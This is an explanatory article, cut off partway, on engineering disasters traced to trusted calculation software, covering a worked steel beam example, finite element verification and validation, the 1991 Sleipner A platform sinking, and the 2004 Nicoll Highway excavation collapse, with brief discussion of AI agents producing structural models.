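# Engineering disasters caused by trusted software, and the certification of AI-produced calculations

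## How engineering calculations are made, checked and signed

Engineers use calculations to decide whether a structure will stand, a machine will run safely or a patient will receive the right dose of radiation. Software has done most of the arithmetic for decades, and a qualified person signs the result and takes responsibility for it. Some signed results have been wrong. The concrete base of the Sleipner A offshore platform sank in a Norwegian fjord in 1991 after its designers relied on a computer analysis that underestimated the forces in its walls. A deep excavation beside Nicoll Highway in Singapore collapsed in 2004 and killed four people. In Panama, in 2000 and 2001, radiotherapy patients died after a planning program gave treatment times that were far too long. AI systems can now build engineering models and run these programs themselves, so it matters more what the signer has examined.

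A very small calculation, such as the design of a steel beam under a house floor, can go wrong in most of the ways a large one can.

### One floor beam

Suppose the owner takes out a wall, and a steel beam has to carry the timber floor above it across a gap of 5 metres. The engineer first estimates the loads. The floor weighs 1.0 kilonewton per square metre (a kilonewton is about the weight of 100 kilograms), and people and furniture may add 1.5. For safety, the engineer multiplies the permanent load, the floor, by 1.35 and the variable load, people and furniture, by 1.5, which gives a total of 3.6 kilonewtons per square metre. *Modelling process* (MacLeod and Weir, 2021) applies the same factors to a roof truss. If the beam supports a strip of floor 3 metres wide, it carries 10.8 kilonewtons on each metre of its length, or 54 kilonewtons over its full length.

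Forgetting a partition or measuring a strip at 2 metres instead of 3 makes the answer wrong. Many programs also combine the loads automatically, and they can do it incorrectly. One designer suspected a widely used package of using wrong factors and of adding snow and wind to the ordinary imposed load on roofs, which the European code does not require. Adding extra load is usually safe, but not when wind is lifting the roof and the imposed load helps to hold it down, a case that the reviewers raise in Building Engineer's *Cross UK Report 1232 & 1170*.

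Next the engineer models the real beam as a straight line, 5 metres long, on two supports that let its ends turn. Everything the line leaves out is an assumption, and people often get one of these wrong. The top of a loaded beam is in compression, and a slender beam will buckle sideways if nothing holds the top in place. Someone has to decide whether the floor will hold it, and then type in an "effective length", the length over which the beam is free to buckle.

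*Structural engineer alerts authority to inadequate steel beam designs*, published in Building Engineer, describes a report to CROSS, a confidential reporting scheme for structural safety. The report came from an engineer who checks applications for a local authority in Britain. Designers had entered beams as fully restrained, and some were inadequate when the engineer treated the whole span as unrestrained. The engineer was finding at least one incorrect design a week, and believed that 30 to 40 percent of structural applications came from people who don't belong to a professional engineering body. These are one person's impressions, but CROSS said it receives many similar reports. Its reviewers suspected that some users expect an automated process to handle everything, although only the user can supply the restraint conditions.

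For this beam the program itself has little to do. The largest bending moment, a measure of how strongly the load bends the beam, is

M = WL/8 = 54 × 5 / 8 = 33.75 kilonewton-metres,

where W is the total load and L the span. The program compares M with the strength of a steel section from its own list and prints a pass or a fail. The list can contain mistakes, as a user discovered in the case behind CROSS's *Incorrect steel section properties in structural analysis software* (2026). Out-of-date programs are another source of wrong answers, and the subject of CROSS's *Risks associated with using outdated design software* (2025).

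MacLeod and Weir call the software's results "accepted output" only after somebody has assessed and approved them. The engineer may read off the wrong load case or fail to notice that a figure is ten times too small. The chosen beam then goes onto a drawing, where parts of the structure can also be left out by mistake. *20 safety lessons from 20 years of CROSS-UK* (2026), a collection by the Institution of Civil Engineers, describes a 2017 case in which drawings generated from a digital model of an eight-storey building lacked several of its columns, and nobody noticed before construction.

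### Finite elements, verification and validation

A formula as short as WL/8 exists for a plain beam. None exists for the walls of an offshore platform or for a floor slab with holes in it, and for those engineers use finite element analysis. The program divides the structure into small pieces, or elements, which meet at points called nodes. The pieces together make up the mesh. Within each piece the program assumes some simple pattern of movement, so that the piece behaves much like a spring: a given push moves it by a known amount. At every node the forces must balance. Writing that condition down for all the nodes at once gives a large set of simultaneous equations,

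K u = F,

where F lists the loads, K holds the stiffness of the assembled pieces and u lists the unknown movements. The program solves for u and works out the stresses from it.

A real structure does not move in such simple patterns, so the answer is approximate. Smaller pieces generally make it more accurate, especially where stress changes sharply over a short distance, because a coarse mesh there can smooth out the peak. The Institution of Structural Engineers' handbook *Computational engineering* has sections on meshes that are too coarse or too fine and on models with no restraint or too much of it. People also still enter most of a model by hand, which leaves plenty of room for mistakes. *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (Geng, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists the inputs as the coordinates of the nodes, the connections between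 them, the supports, the materials and the loads. *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that a realistic model often takes hundreds to thousands of steps.

Verification means showing that the program solves its equations correctly. Validation means showing, by comparison with measurements, that the equations describe the real thing well enough for the intended use. The distinction matters because a program can correctly solve the wrong equations. Software companies publish verification tests. In Tekla's *1st order linear*, the program's results for the support force, bending moment and deflection of a cantilever, a beam held at one end only, match beam theory exactly. This is good evidence that the program solves its equations correctly, but no evidence that the wall of a particular house will hold the end of a real cantilever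 rigidly.

In *Verification & Validation* (2021), a discussion published by the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, simulation specialist William Oberkampf pointed out that a user can switch a program with one click from a model in which the material always springs back to one in which it can deform permanently. This changes the mathematics and all the assumptions that come with it. Oberkampf also thought that vendors' testing against exact solutions was often weaker than it should be. Alexander Karl, another participant, reminded users that they, not the vendor, remain responsible for the result.

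To validate a calculation, engineers rely on the tests behind the design codes and review their assumptions one at a time, rather than loading a finished house floor until it breaks. Terms vary slightly between texts. MacLeod and Weir call the review of assumptions "validation" and use "results verification" for checking that the engineer has implemented the model correctly.

MacLeod and Weir's worked example is a 10.5-metre roof truss with timber members and steel cables as diagonals. The computer model let every diagonal push as well as pull, but a cable can only pull. Half of the diagonals in the model were therefore carrying forces that no real cable could carry, and in the real truss their partners would have to take up most of that load. This error showed up in the list of assumptions, but none of the numerical checks would have caught it. The support forces added up to the applied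 load of 85.4 kilonewtons. A hand estimate based on WL/8 put the force in the main timbers at midspan at 149.5 kilonewtons, 3 percent above the computer's 145.1. A hand estimate of the sag was 22 percent above the computer's, but MacLeod and Weir could explain most of the difference. One of the hand calculations even made the same mistake as the model, since it divided the force in the end panel equally between the two diagonals.

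### The check and the signature

An independent check is a review by someone who did not make the calculation, ideally with a separate model and method. For the floor beam, a second engineer can do this in a few minutes by adding up the loads, working out 33.75 by hand and asking what is holding the top of the beam. A checker who only rereads the first engineer's input may find a mistyped number but is likely to accept the assumption about restraint. MacLeod and Weir consider many kinds of comparison useful, from a back-of-an-envelope estimate to a complete repeat with different software and people, and they warn that two models can agree by accident.

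The word "checked" on a cover sheet could stand for very different amounts of work. On IStructE's *Calculation model design and check certificate*, the designer confirms having checked the package personally, and the checker confirms that the data are accurate, the methods suitable and the results consistent with the inputs. But the form provides for four depths of check. At the first, the checker reviews the design process and confirms that someone has done all the required calculations. The second consists of spot checks on critical elements, and the third is a basic search for failures that could bring the structure down. The checker examines every element in detail only at the fourth.

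Who may sign depends on the country. In the United States, each state licenses engineers. California's law is set out in the *Professional Engineers Act* (2025) from BPELSG, the state's licensing board. It requires a licensed civil engineer to prepare civil engineering calculations or be in responsible charge of them, which roughly means controlling the work with independent judgment. That engineer must sign and seal the final calculations. The seal is a stamp by which a licensed engineer takes professional responsibility for a document. Under the same law, an engineer who "certifies" something gives a professional opinion about it, not a guarantee. One exemption lets anyone draw up plans for a wood-framed house of up to two storeys, but if part of the house departs from conventional framing, as a steel beam might, the building official must require a licensed engineer or architect for that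 part. Canadian engineers also need a licence, from the regulator of their province or territory, and seal their work.

In the United Kingdom the same beam needs no licensed engineer. "Chartered Engineer" is a protected title, but in general anyone may practise engineering, according to the Engineering Council's *Recognition in the UK*. The exceptions include reservoirs, higher-risk buildings and work under Scotland's register of structural engineers. The government is now reviewing the arrangement for England, which the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Call for evidence* (2026) describes as having developed unevenly. In a strategy due in spring 2027, the government will consider whether to reserve some activities for suitably qualified people, according to the Institution of Fire Engineers' *A single construction regulator*. Until then, CROSS can only recommend that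 a chartered engineer sign off every structural design. The term "certifying engineer" covers both American engineers who seal calculations and British engineers who sign them.

### Four ways in which software takes part

The beam program is a conventional analysis program. An engineer supplies the model, fixed code solves the equations, and the same input should give the same output. The program's maker can test it against known answers, but every user is exposed to any defects that remain.

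Many engineers would calculate this beam in a spreadsheet programmed by themselves or by a colleague who left the firm years ago. The formulas are hidden behind the numbers, and often nobody outside the office has tested them.

A surrogate model predicts the result for a new case without solving the equations. Developers train it on the results of many earlier simulations, and it produces a prediction in a fraction of the time a simulation takes. The predicted forces are not guaranteed to balance, and there is little reason to trust a prediction for a structure unlike those in the training data.

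An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps and can run other software. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of using a language model to analyse a beam. In the first, the model is asked for the support forces and writes the numbers directly as text. In the second, an agent writes and runs a short script for OpenSeesPy, a finite element library, so that a conventional solver does the arithmetic. Geng and colleagues later modelled three-dimensional building frames, using separate agents for nodes, girders, slabs, columns, supports and loads, and obtained correct models in about 90 percent of runs. The written descriptions they gave the agents already specified the loads, the supports and the properties of every member, so a person had made the assumptions and the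 agents turned them into a model. An engineer who lets an agent decide how a beam is supported is delegating some of those assumptions as well.

### What "caused by software" means

A disaster counts here as caused by software if people relied on a program's wrong output and the disaster would not have happened without that output. The program need not have been defective, because a user may have entered the wrong effective length or chosen a model that did not fit the structure. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers once attributed 58 percent of computer errors to the user, 25 percent to software and 13 percent to hardware, according to HPAC Engineering's *The Computer in Engineering*. The hardware share suggests that the figures are old. Lockhart (2026), in *Calculation models*, a guide for structural engineers, says that failures often begin with reasonable assumptions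 that nobody examined.

The software is never the whole cause, either. In one large British house, a blockwork wall stood on a concrete slab, and the designer's finite element model treated the wall as concrete. When the designer exported the slab to a second program to calculate its reinforcement, the wall became a line of equivalent stiffness, so the modelled slab was partly supported by a beam as deep as the wall was high. The builders cast the slab with about half the reinforcement it needed. Cracks in the wall revealed the error, and the repair involved installing a heavy steel beam, taking down ceilings and diverting services.

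In Building Engineer's *Cross Report*, the CROSS reviewers list the missed chances to catch the error. A quick look at the stresses in the wall would have shown values that made no sense for masonry. Apparently nobody made a simple hand estimate. Nobody in the office or on site thought that so little steel looked odd. After a similar case, described in Building Engineer's *Further example of incorrect finite element modelling*, CROSS advised designers to enter masonry walls only as loads, except in rare cases. Nothing in the account of the slab suggests that either program solved its equations wrongly.

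Engineers' reliance on a program matters just as much when the program is at fault. In a 2016 case that ICE recounts, a building control officer noticed a recurring calculation error, which was caused by a flaw in the design software. The designers had submitted their calculations without spotting the error.

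## The Sleipner A platform and errors in finite element models

The published accounts of the Sleipner A accident attribute the loss to the way engineers divided one kind of wall into finite elements and read the forces from the result, and to reinforcement that was missing or too short. They do not attribute it to a bug in the analysis program. The structure was the concrete base of a gas platform, which Norwegian Contractors was building near Stavanger for Statoil, Norway's state oil company. The firm had already delivered eleven bases of the same type.

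### The sinking on 23 August 1991

A base of this type, known as a Condeep, is a cluster of tall hollow concrete cells that floats during construction. A few of the cells continue upwards as shafts to hold up the deck. To fit the deck, the crew lets water into the cells until the base is almost submerged, floats the deck over the top and pumps the water out again, so that the base rises and lifts the deck. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) explains that this takes the base about 20 metres deeper than it will be in service, so the water pressure on its walls is highest while it is still in the fjord. Very thick walls would stop the base from floating, so designers work with rather low safety factors.

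The crew was slowly lowering the base when, at 05.49, a loud bang came from inside it, followed by two smaller ones. Fog filled one of the drilling shafts, and when it cleared, the water inside seemed to be boiling, according to *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991), the Oil & Gas Journal's account of Statoil's investigation. Almost 1,000 tonnes of water a minute was pouring in (Norwegian Petroleum Museum, *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen*), and the pumps could not keep up. The base sank about 18 minutes after the first bang. It imploded on the way down and left a heap of rubble on the fjord bed. Collins and colleagues put the total loss at about 700 million dollars.

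Nobody died in the accident. OGJ's *Substructure Sinking May Delay Sleipner Gas* (1991), published ten days later, says that all 22 people on board got off safely. Lindberg's *Sleipner A GBS*, a history from the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, gives the same number and reports no injuries. Wackers's *Resonating Cultures* (2004), which draws on both companies' internal investigations, explains that Norway held no public inquiry because there were no deaths and no environmental damage. A few later web pages differ. Bad.Technology's *Sleipner A*, for example, says one worker was killed, but none of the accounts closer to the event supports this. Ten people died in the same fjord in 1985, when a barge that mixed concrete for an earlier platform capsized.

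### What a tricell is

Sleipner A had 24 cells. Their outer walls were curved, but the walls between neighbouring cells were straight. Where three of these straight walls met, they enclosed a narrow triangular space called a tricell. The platform had 32 tricells. Statoil's investigators concluded that the wall between a tricell and the drilling shaft had cracked, after considering 24 other explanations.

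Each tricell was open at the top, so it filled with sea water as soon as the tops of the cells went under. The shaft on the other side of the wall was not full of water, so the wall had to resist the difference in pressure. On some earlier platforms, Norwegian Contractors had closed the tops of the tricells and fitted pipes that let the crew control the water pressure inside. Each tricell on Sleipner A had only a hole, eventually 50 centimetres across. Wackers asked the engineers why but never got a definite answer, though leaving out the pipes and valves saved money.

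The wall failed about 65 metres below the water surface. Some accounts mistake this for the depth of the base. The crew planned to lower the 110-metre structure until about 6 metres remained above the surface, and they had about 5 metres to go, so the bottom of the base was about 99 metres down. Statoil placed the crack 32 metres above the bottom, which puts it about 67 metres below the surface, close to the 65 that Collins and colleagues give.

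### The hand check

The pressure of sea water rises by about 10 kilonewtons per square metre for every metre of depth. At the planned depth, the critical part of the wall would have been under 70 metres of water. The pressure there would have been about 700 kilonewtons per square metre, equal to the weight of about 70 tonnes on each square metre of concrete.

Consider a horizontal strip of this wall, 1 metre high, which spans a distance L between two tricell corners. The water pushes on it with a force w for each metre of its length, or wL in total. Only the two ends can resist that push. The strip is symmetrical, so each end takes half:

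V = wL/2.

V is the shear force at the support, the force that tends to slide the wall past the corner. The formula follows from equilibrium alone, so it does not depend on the stiffness of the corners, the behaviour of the concrete or the finite element mesh.

NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a reanalysis set as a challenge for engineers, uses a simplified tricell in which the wall spans 5 metres. At the planned depth this gives

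V = 700 × 5 / 2 = 1,750 kilonewtons

on every metre of the wall's height. Statoil found that the computer analysis had produced only 53 percent of the correct shear, which for this strip would be about 930 kilonewtons. That is where the usual figure of a 47 percent underestimate comes from. Wackers gives 43 percent and NAFEMS about 45.

Collins and colleagues give both the wall's strength and the strength it needed as heads of water, and the same formula converts each head into a shear force.

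| | Head of water (metres) | Shear at the end of the wall (kilonewtons per metre of height) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer's shear at the planned depth | 37 | 930 |
| The same with a safety factor of 1.5 | 56 | 1,390 |
| Load at which the wall failed | 65 | 1,625 |
| True load at the planned depth | 70 | 1,750 |
| The same with a safety factor of 1.5 | 105 | 2,625 |
| Strength according to the design code | 120 | 3,000 |

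The last row shows a separate mistake. The shear strength formula in the Norwegian concrete code of 1977, which was influenced by the American code of 1971, gave a value almost twice the wall's real strength. According to Collins and colleagues, the design method greatly exaggerated how much compression along a wall's length increases its shear strength.

Either mistake alone could have hidden the problem. With the computer's shear and the wall's true strength, the designers would have compared 56 metres with 65 and passed the wall. With the true shear and the code's strength, they would have compared 105 with 120 and also passed it. These margins are only rough, because real codes apply their safety factors in several places. On these figures, the hand check would have shown at once that the computer's shear was wrong by nearly half, but it would have revealed that the wall was too weak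 only if that discovery had made somebody look harder at the strength formula as well. Statoil's investigators also thought that correct forces would not have been enough, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis, which nobody had made.

### Where half of the shear went

The engineers analysed the whole base at once in a "global analysis", using 23,000 elements in a well-established program called NASTRAN. Because computing time was expensive and the structure was so large, each tricell wall had only a few elements.

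At first the model had six elements across the wall. The design team then found that the wall was too long for its thickness. Thickening it would have added weight, so they shortened the span by filling in the sharp corners of the tricell with concrete, and represented the filling with a triangular element. That left four elements across the wall. Wackers reports that colleagues considered this a smart solution and that nobody expected it to make the analysis less accurate. Some elements were also skewed, with angles 13 and 26 degrees away from a right angle.

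The program finds a solution in which the forces at the nodes balance the applied load, but the stresses it then calculates inside each element need not balance that load. It usually calculates these stresses at a few sampling points, called Gauss points. The simple elements in NAFEMS's study each have one, at the centre.

The shear in the wall increases linearly from zero at midspan to wL/2 at the support. A value taken at the middle of an element therefore underestimates the shear at the support, unless the analyst extrapolates to that point. If the wall has four equal elements, the centre of the last one is L/8 from the support, where the true shear is three quarters of its maximum.

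Skewing the elements makes this worse. In a rectangular element under uniform pressure, the stress at the centre exactly matches the true average across the wall's thickness. NAFEMS tested a mesh of distorted elements similar to Sleipner's, and the shear was about 48 percent too low even at the element's centre. Multiplying the remaining 52 percent by three quarters leaves 39 percent of the true shear at the support, an error of 61 percent, close to NAFEMS's figure of 62 percent.

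This explains how such a large error can arise but does not reconstruct the original calculation. NAFEMS used a flat model with four-node elements, whereas the Sleipner engineers used solid blocks with eight nodes, which should have performed somewhat better. It is partly luck that 48 is so close to Statoil's 47.

Refining the mesh does not fully correct the shear calculated from stresses. At a sharp corner the theoretical stress is infinite, which makes the computed stresses nearby inaccurate. Even on NAFEMS's finest mesh, adding up the stresses across the end of the wall gave two different answers, one from the elements on each side of the section, and these differed by about a fifth of the true shear. Adding up the forces at the nodes of the same simplified model gave the exact shear even on the coarsest mesh. Testing the program against beam theory, as in the verification tests that software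 companies publish, would not have revealed these problems to the engineers, because such tests normally use a regular mesh.

### Missing stirrups and short bars

A second program took the forces from the global analysis, compared them with the strength of the concrete and worked out where the walls needed steel. Shear cracks concrete diagonally through its thickness. Stirrups are steel bars that run from one face of the wall to the other, crossing these cracks and holding the concrete together. The lower part of the tricell walls had stirrups 12 millimetres in diameter, 170 millimetres apart in each direction. Higher up there were half as many, and they stopped altogether just below the place where the wall failed, because the computer had calculated that the concrete there was strong enough without them.

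The other important steel lay across the corner of the tricell, where water pressure pushes the walls apart. The corners of Norwegian Contractors' Statfjord A platform had cracked in the 1970s, so on later platforms the company used bars bent like bicycle handlebars to stop any crack from spreading. For Sleipner A, it asked the engineering firm Dr. techn. Olav Olsen, which was designing the reinforcement, whether straight bars with a steel plate at each end would do instead. These T-headed bars were easier to place, and the contractor had some left over after using about 80,000 of them on an earlier platform. The firm agreed. The bars were about a metre long, and the crack that sank the platform ran around their ends.

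After the accident the firm hired Michael Collins and Frank Vecchio of the University of Toronto to find the cause. Their program allowed for the cracking of concrete, which the original analysis did not. Its first run predicted that the wall would fail at a head of 62 metres, and the actual failure was estimated to have occurred at 65 metres. This was not a blind test, because they already knew that the wall had failed. Full-scale tests of wall sections at Borås in Sweden also confirmed the cause.

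The Toronto team then ran 14 analyses to find out what would have saved the wall. Without stirrups, the T-headed bars hardly helped until they were about 1.3 metres long and reached three quarters of the way into the wall. With stirrups, bars 0.8 metres long made a large difference. Either carrying the stirrups further up or making the bars about half a metre longer would have let the wall resist another 20 metres of water. It would then have withstood about 85 metres, enough to survive the 70-metre load when the deck was fitted but not enough to meet the safety factor of 1.5.

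Norwegian Contractors was also building the Draugen platform for Shell at the time. According to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, the platform's base contained the same error. Shell stopped work on it for about three months and had its own staff and outsiders repeat the calculations.

### Was the size effect a third cause?

*Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (Holand, 1997) attributes the loss to two simultaneous errors: an inaccurate finite element analysis and poorly arranged reinforcement. Ivar Holand worked at SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute that advised Statoil's investigation. Zdeněk Bažant, a specialist in concrete fracture at Northwestern University, has argued that the investigations overlooked another cause, the size effect.

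A large concrete member without stirrups fails in shear at a lower stress than a small one of the same shape and material. As a crack grows, the structure releases stored energy, and the growth of the crack uses energy up. The energy released increases roughly with the square of the member's size, but the energy used increases only in proportion to it, so large members fail more suddenly. Dönmez and Bažant (2018), in *Critique of Critical Shear Crack Theory (CSCT) for fib Model Code Articles*, give the formula that the American Concrete Institute had approved for its 2019 code:

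v = v₀ / √(1 + d/d₀).

Here v is the shear stress at failure, v₀ the value for a very small member, d the depth of the member from its compressed face to its main reinforcement, and d₀ a constant of 10 inches (254 millimetres). Bažant published the underlying law in 1984, four years before the design of Sleipner A, but the institute's committees argued about it for three decades.

The wall in NAFEMS's model is about 0.55 metres thick, so d is roughly 500 millimetres and the formula gives 0.58 v₀. For a laboratory beam half as deep, it gives 0.71 v₀. A strength rule based on tests of such beams would therefore overrate the wall by about a fifth, and correcting it would reduce the code's 120 metres to about 98. This very rough calculation suggests that the size effect could have turned a pass into a narrow failure if the designers had known the true shear. It would not have changed the result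 of the check with the shear they actually had, and the corrected figure is still far above 65 metres. The size effect is probably better seen as part of the error in the code's strength formula than as a separate cause.

Both camps agree that the size effect exists. Collins, Quach and Bentz (2020), in *Shear behaviour of thick slabs*, tested a strip of slab 4 metres thick and another 300 millimetres thick, and found that the 2014 American code could dangerously overestimate the shear strength of thick members without stirrups. The camps disagree about the mechanism. In the Toronto theory, strength depends on crack width because a wider crack transfers less force between its sides. Dönmez and Bažant doubt that width matters much, because in their simulations only 18 percent of the shear force crossed the main crack at failure in a small beam, and 2.9 percent in a large one. Defenders of crack-width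 theories reply that the theories also reproduce the size effect and give designers a better physical understanding of the failure. Under either theory, the practical advice to a designer in 1988 would have been to put stirrups in thick walls.

### Why the reviews missed it

Specialist companies, most recently Veritec, had carried out the global analysis of earlier platforms. For Sleipner A, Norwegian Contractors did this analysis in-house, its first for a platform it would also build, and estimated that the work would take half the hours an outside firm had quoted. After oil prices collapsed in 1986, Statoil wanted to spend fewer of its own hours on reviews, so it relied on the contractor's quality assurance. Veritec stayed on as independent reviewer but saw only the documents Statoil selected.

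Veritec raised a concern about badly shaped elements. Two consultants then reviewed the irregular elements in the model and suggested improving some of them, mostly in the domes on top of the cells. The team left the irregular elements in the tricells unchanged because its handbook said that results were generally good for skew angles of up to 45 degrees, and because a previous platform had similar elements in its domes. The discussion was about the shape of the elements, but what mattered was whether the shear was right. Nobody appears to have compared the shear at the end of a wall with half the load on that wall.

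The software also checked several thousand locations under several hundred load combinations and selected the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. Collins and colleagues point out that it never selected the ends of the tricell walls, because it underestimated the shear there and overestimated the strength. A manual check of only the locations that software selects will miss any that it has wrongly passed.

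Later steps gave people little chance to notice the error. The printed analysis report included only some of the results, and the rest went straight into the reinforcement program as data files. To save money, the engineers drew each tricell only once, with every bar that might be needed. A separate list gave the number of each bar to place at each level, so a missing stirrup appeared as a zero in the list. Someone proposed a minimum amount of steel at every level, regardless of the computer's output, but the others rejected the idea because it would add weight and cost and they trusted the results. Statoil's investigators criticised the small number of independent evaluations.

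Wackers concludes from this that there was "no error". No rule prohibited skewed elements, each decision looked sensible at the time, and the design passed every review. On this view, the errors became visible only after the platform had sunk. The argument is persuasive about the individual decisions. It is also a useful corrective to a professor's claim, made to Wackers, that any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen the mistake. There were thousands of locations to check, and the student would have needed to know where to look.

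It fails for the shear force, though. An end shear of about half of wL/2 violates equilibrium, which was as true in 1988 as after the accident. The team also had a reason to look at the tricells in particular, since the cracks at Statfjord A had shown that these corners were vulnerable.

### The replacement

Statoil had promised to deliver gas from October 1993, so it needed a new base quickly. Tracking down every flaw in the analysis and design software would have taken too long. According to Collins and colleagues, the engineers went back to the slide-rule methods of the first Condeep platforms, and by the time new computer results arrived, they had designed the whole structure by hand and the contractor had built most of it. In Wackers's slightly different account, the new base basically followed the original design, with thicker walls and better tricell corners, and the engineers used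 hand calculations to check the global analysis. They also ran full-scale tests before each new stage of loading, which Wackers thinks nobody would have paid for before the accident.

The new base contained much more reinforcement. It was joined to its deck in the Gandsfjord at the end of April 1993, the same operation for which the crew had been preparing the first base. Gas production began that August.

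## Models used outside their valid range at Nicoll Highway and on Columbia

The designers of Sleipner A could have found the right shear force with the program they had, by adding up the forces at the nodes. A finer mesh or a more careful reading of the output does not help, however, when the equations leave out something that determines the result. Validation is meant to catch such omissions, but measurements support a model only in conditions similar to those in which they were taken.

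In Singapore, designers got a reassuring answer from a soil model that did not suit the soil. When engineers assessed damage to the space shuttle Columbia, they used a formula far outside its tested range, and the result was alarming.

### The excavation beside Nicoll Highway

In 2004 a joint venture of the contractors Nishimatsu and Lum Chang was digging a trench 30 metres deep for the Circle Line, an underground railway. The ground was soft marine clay on land reclaimed from the sea. Concrete walls held back the clay on either side, and as the workers dug, they added levels of horizontal steel struts to keep the walls apart. At 3.30 pm on 20 April an 80-metre length of the excavation collapsed. Endicott's *Case Histories of Failure of Deep Excavation* describes a crater more than 100 metres across and up to 15 metres deep. Six lanes of Nicoll Highway sank by as much as 13 metres. Four construction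 workers died, but no vehicle was caught in the collapse.

A Committee of Inquiry found two critical design errors, according to the Singapore Government's *Committee of Inquiry Concludes String of Critical Design Errors Caused Collapse* (2005), which includes the Committee's own summary. The use of "Method A" made the wall too weak, and the connections in the strut system were also too weak. Only the first error concerns the soil model.

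### Method A

Clay consists of fine grains with water in the gaps. The grains carry part of any load and the water carries the rest. The part that presses the grains together is called the effective stress. Clay gets its strength from friction between grains, so it is stronger when the effective stress is higher. The friction angle φ′ measures how much strength a given effective stress provides.

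If clay is loaded slowly, water flows into or out of it until the water pressure settles. Engineers call this drained behaviour. Marine clay lets water through so slowly that the water is practically trapped during an excavation, and the behaviour is undrained. Soft clay tends to pack more tightly when sheared, but the trapped water prevents this. The water pressure rises, which pushes the grains apart and weakens the clay.

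The designers used Plaxis, a finite element program for soil. Structure magazine (2021) explains that a Plaxis user can enter the undrained strength of a clay directly, or can model undrained behaviour with the effective stress parameters (friction angle and cohesion). The designers used the second approach in a form called Method A, in which the program calculates the undrained strength from those parameters.

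A short calculation gives the strength that this implies. Let σ′ be the vertical effective stress, take the cohesion as zero and let φ′ be 24 degrees, whose sine is 0.407. In clay that has settled under its own weight, a common rule puts the horizontal effective stress at (1 − sin φ′) times the vertical, here 0.593σ′. The average of the two is 0.797σ′. In a simple soil model, which treats clay as elastic until it reaches the friction limit, undrained shearing does not change this average. The undrained strength is therefore

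c = 0.797σ′ × sin φ′ = 0.797σ′ × 0.407 = 0.32σ′.

Engineers typically measure a strength of about 0.22σ′ in Singapore's marine clay. With the same friction angle, the average effective stress at failure must then be 0.22σ′ / 0.407, or 0.54σ′. In the real clay, rising water pressure has removed about a third of the stress that held the grains together. The simple model does not account for this, so its strength of 0.32σ′ is nearly 50 percent too high. Davies, an expert to the inquiry, also put the overestimate at some 50 percent in a talk reported in Tunnels and Tunnelling.

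The figure of 0.22 is uncertain. Results for this clay run from about 0.18 to 0.3 depending on the kind of test, and a designer who trusted only the highest would have seen little wrong with 0.32. But Davies also described tests near the collapse, in which a crew pushes an instrumented cone into the ground and works out the strength from the soil's resistance. They showed almost no increase in strength with depth in the lower part of the clay, as one would expect if the clay was still settling under the weight of the reclaimed land, with the water carrying some of that weight. A model that multiplies a friction factor by the effective stress of fully settled clay gives a strength that keeps rising with depth, so its error would have been largest near the bottom of the excavation.

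The trouble at Nicoll Highway seems to have come from combining drained parameters with a soil model too simple to predict the water pressure, not from effective stress parameters themselves. In *Re‐Analysis of Deep Excavation Collapse Using a Generalized Effective Stress Soil Model*, Corral and Whittle (2010) analysed the collapse again using MIT-E3, a more advanced effective stress model, and laboratory tests that became available only after the inquiry. Their results came reasonably close to the measured wall movements and strut loads, and confirmed the earlier explanation of how the excavation failed. Because they did this work after the collapse, it does not show that the designers could have made the same prediction in advance.

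### What the wall had to carry

The Committee found that the soil model had underestimated the forces on the walls. A rough calculation shows why. Consider a point on the wall 35 metres down, which is 5 metres below the bottom of the finished excavation. The clay behind the wall pushes on it with the weight of everything above that point, less 2c, because the clay's own strength holds some of it back. The clay in front has 30 metres less above it, and can resist with that smaller weight plus 2c. The difference, which the wall has to carry, is

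p = γH − 4c,

where γ is the weight of a cubic metre of clay and H is the depth of the excavation.

If the clay weighs 16 kilonewtons per cubic metre and the water table is at the surface, γH is 480 kilonewtons per square metre and the vertical effective stress at this depth is about 210. The measured ratio of 0.22 gives a strength of 46 and a net pressure of about 295. Method A's ratio of 0.32 gives a strength of 67 and a net pressure of about 210. The designer would have underestimated the load that bends the lower part of the wall by nearly 30 percent.

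This leaves out the other soil layers and the stiffness of the wall, so it can't replace the inquiry's own analyses, but the direction of the error is clear. Bending grows in proportion to load, and movement grows at least as fast, because clay that has reached its full strength offers no further resistance. A wall designed using Method A would therefore have had too little bending strength, and the site team would have expected it to move less than it did.

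### The strut connections

Each strut pressed against a waler, a horizontal steel beam that runs along the wall and spreads the strut's force. The designers had made the connections between struts and walers too weak, an error unrelated to the soil model, and the builders then weakened the system further by departing from the design. According to the Committee, these problems together left the strut system about 50 percent weaker than it should have been.

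The collapse began when the connections on the ninth level of struts gave way and their load passed to the rest of the retaining system, which could not carry it. Because a steel detail failed first, it is fair to ask whether the software caused the disaster. The Committee attributed the catastrophic collapse to both the failed connections and the inability of the whole retaining system, which included the weak wall, to take the extra load. Stronger connections might have prevented the collapse, or a stronger wall might have contained it. MIT News reported that Andrew Whittle, one of the four international experts chosen to investigate the accident, told a class that failure is "always a combination of factors". The original design was also based on a misinterpretation of the local geology, which better software would not have corrected.

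### A year of warnings

Unlike the crew at Sleipner A, the people at Nicoll Highway had many signs that the calculation was wrong. The Singapore Government's summary refers to site problems from March 2003 onwards. The walls moved too far and cracked, letting in water and soil, and the ground settled. Walers and the plates that stiffened them buckled, and concrete supports failed. On the last day, workers heard loud "thung" sounds from the struts for six hours.

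The contractor had instruments to measure wall movement, with review levels that were supposed to trigger action. Readings at the section that later collapsed repeatedly exceeded those levels, but nobody stopped the work. Nobody took daily readings from the instruments at key points during critical periods, and the Committee called the interpretation of the data perfunctory.

Instead the contractor revised the calculation by back-analysis. In a back-analysis, an engineer adjusts the numbers in a model until its predictions match the movements measured so far, then uses it to predict later ones. This is sensible if the model contains the right mechanism, but if it doesn't, the engineer can often still get a match by changing some other number. Suppose a wall has moved twice as far as predicted because the clay is weaker than the model assumes. Making the clay in the model less stiff can reproduce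 the movement while leaving its strength too high. The adjusted model then fits every reading to date but does not show that the clay is close to its limit.

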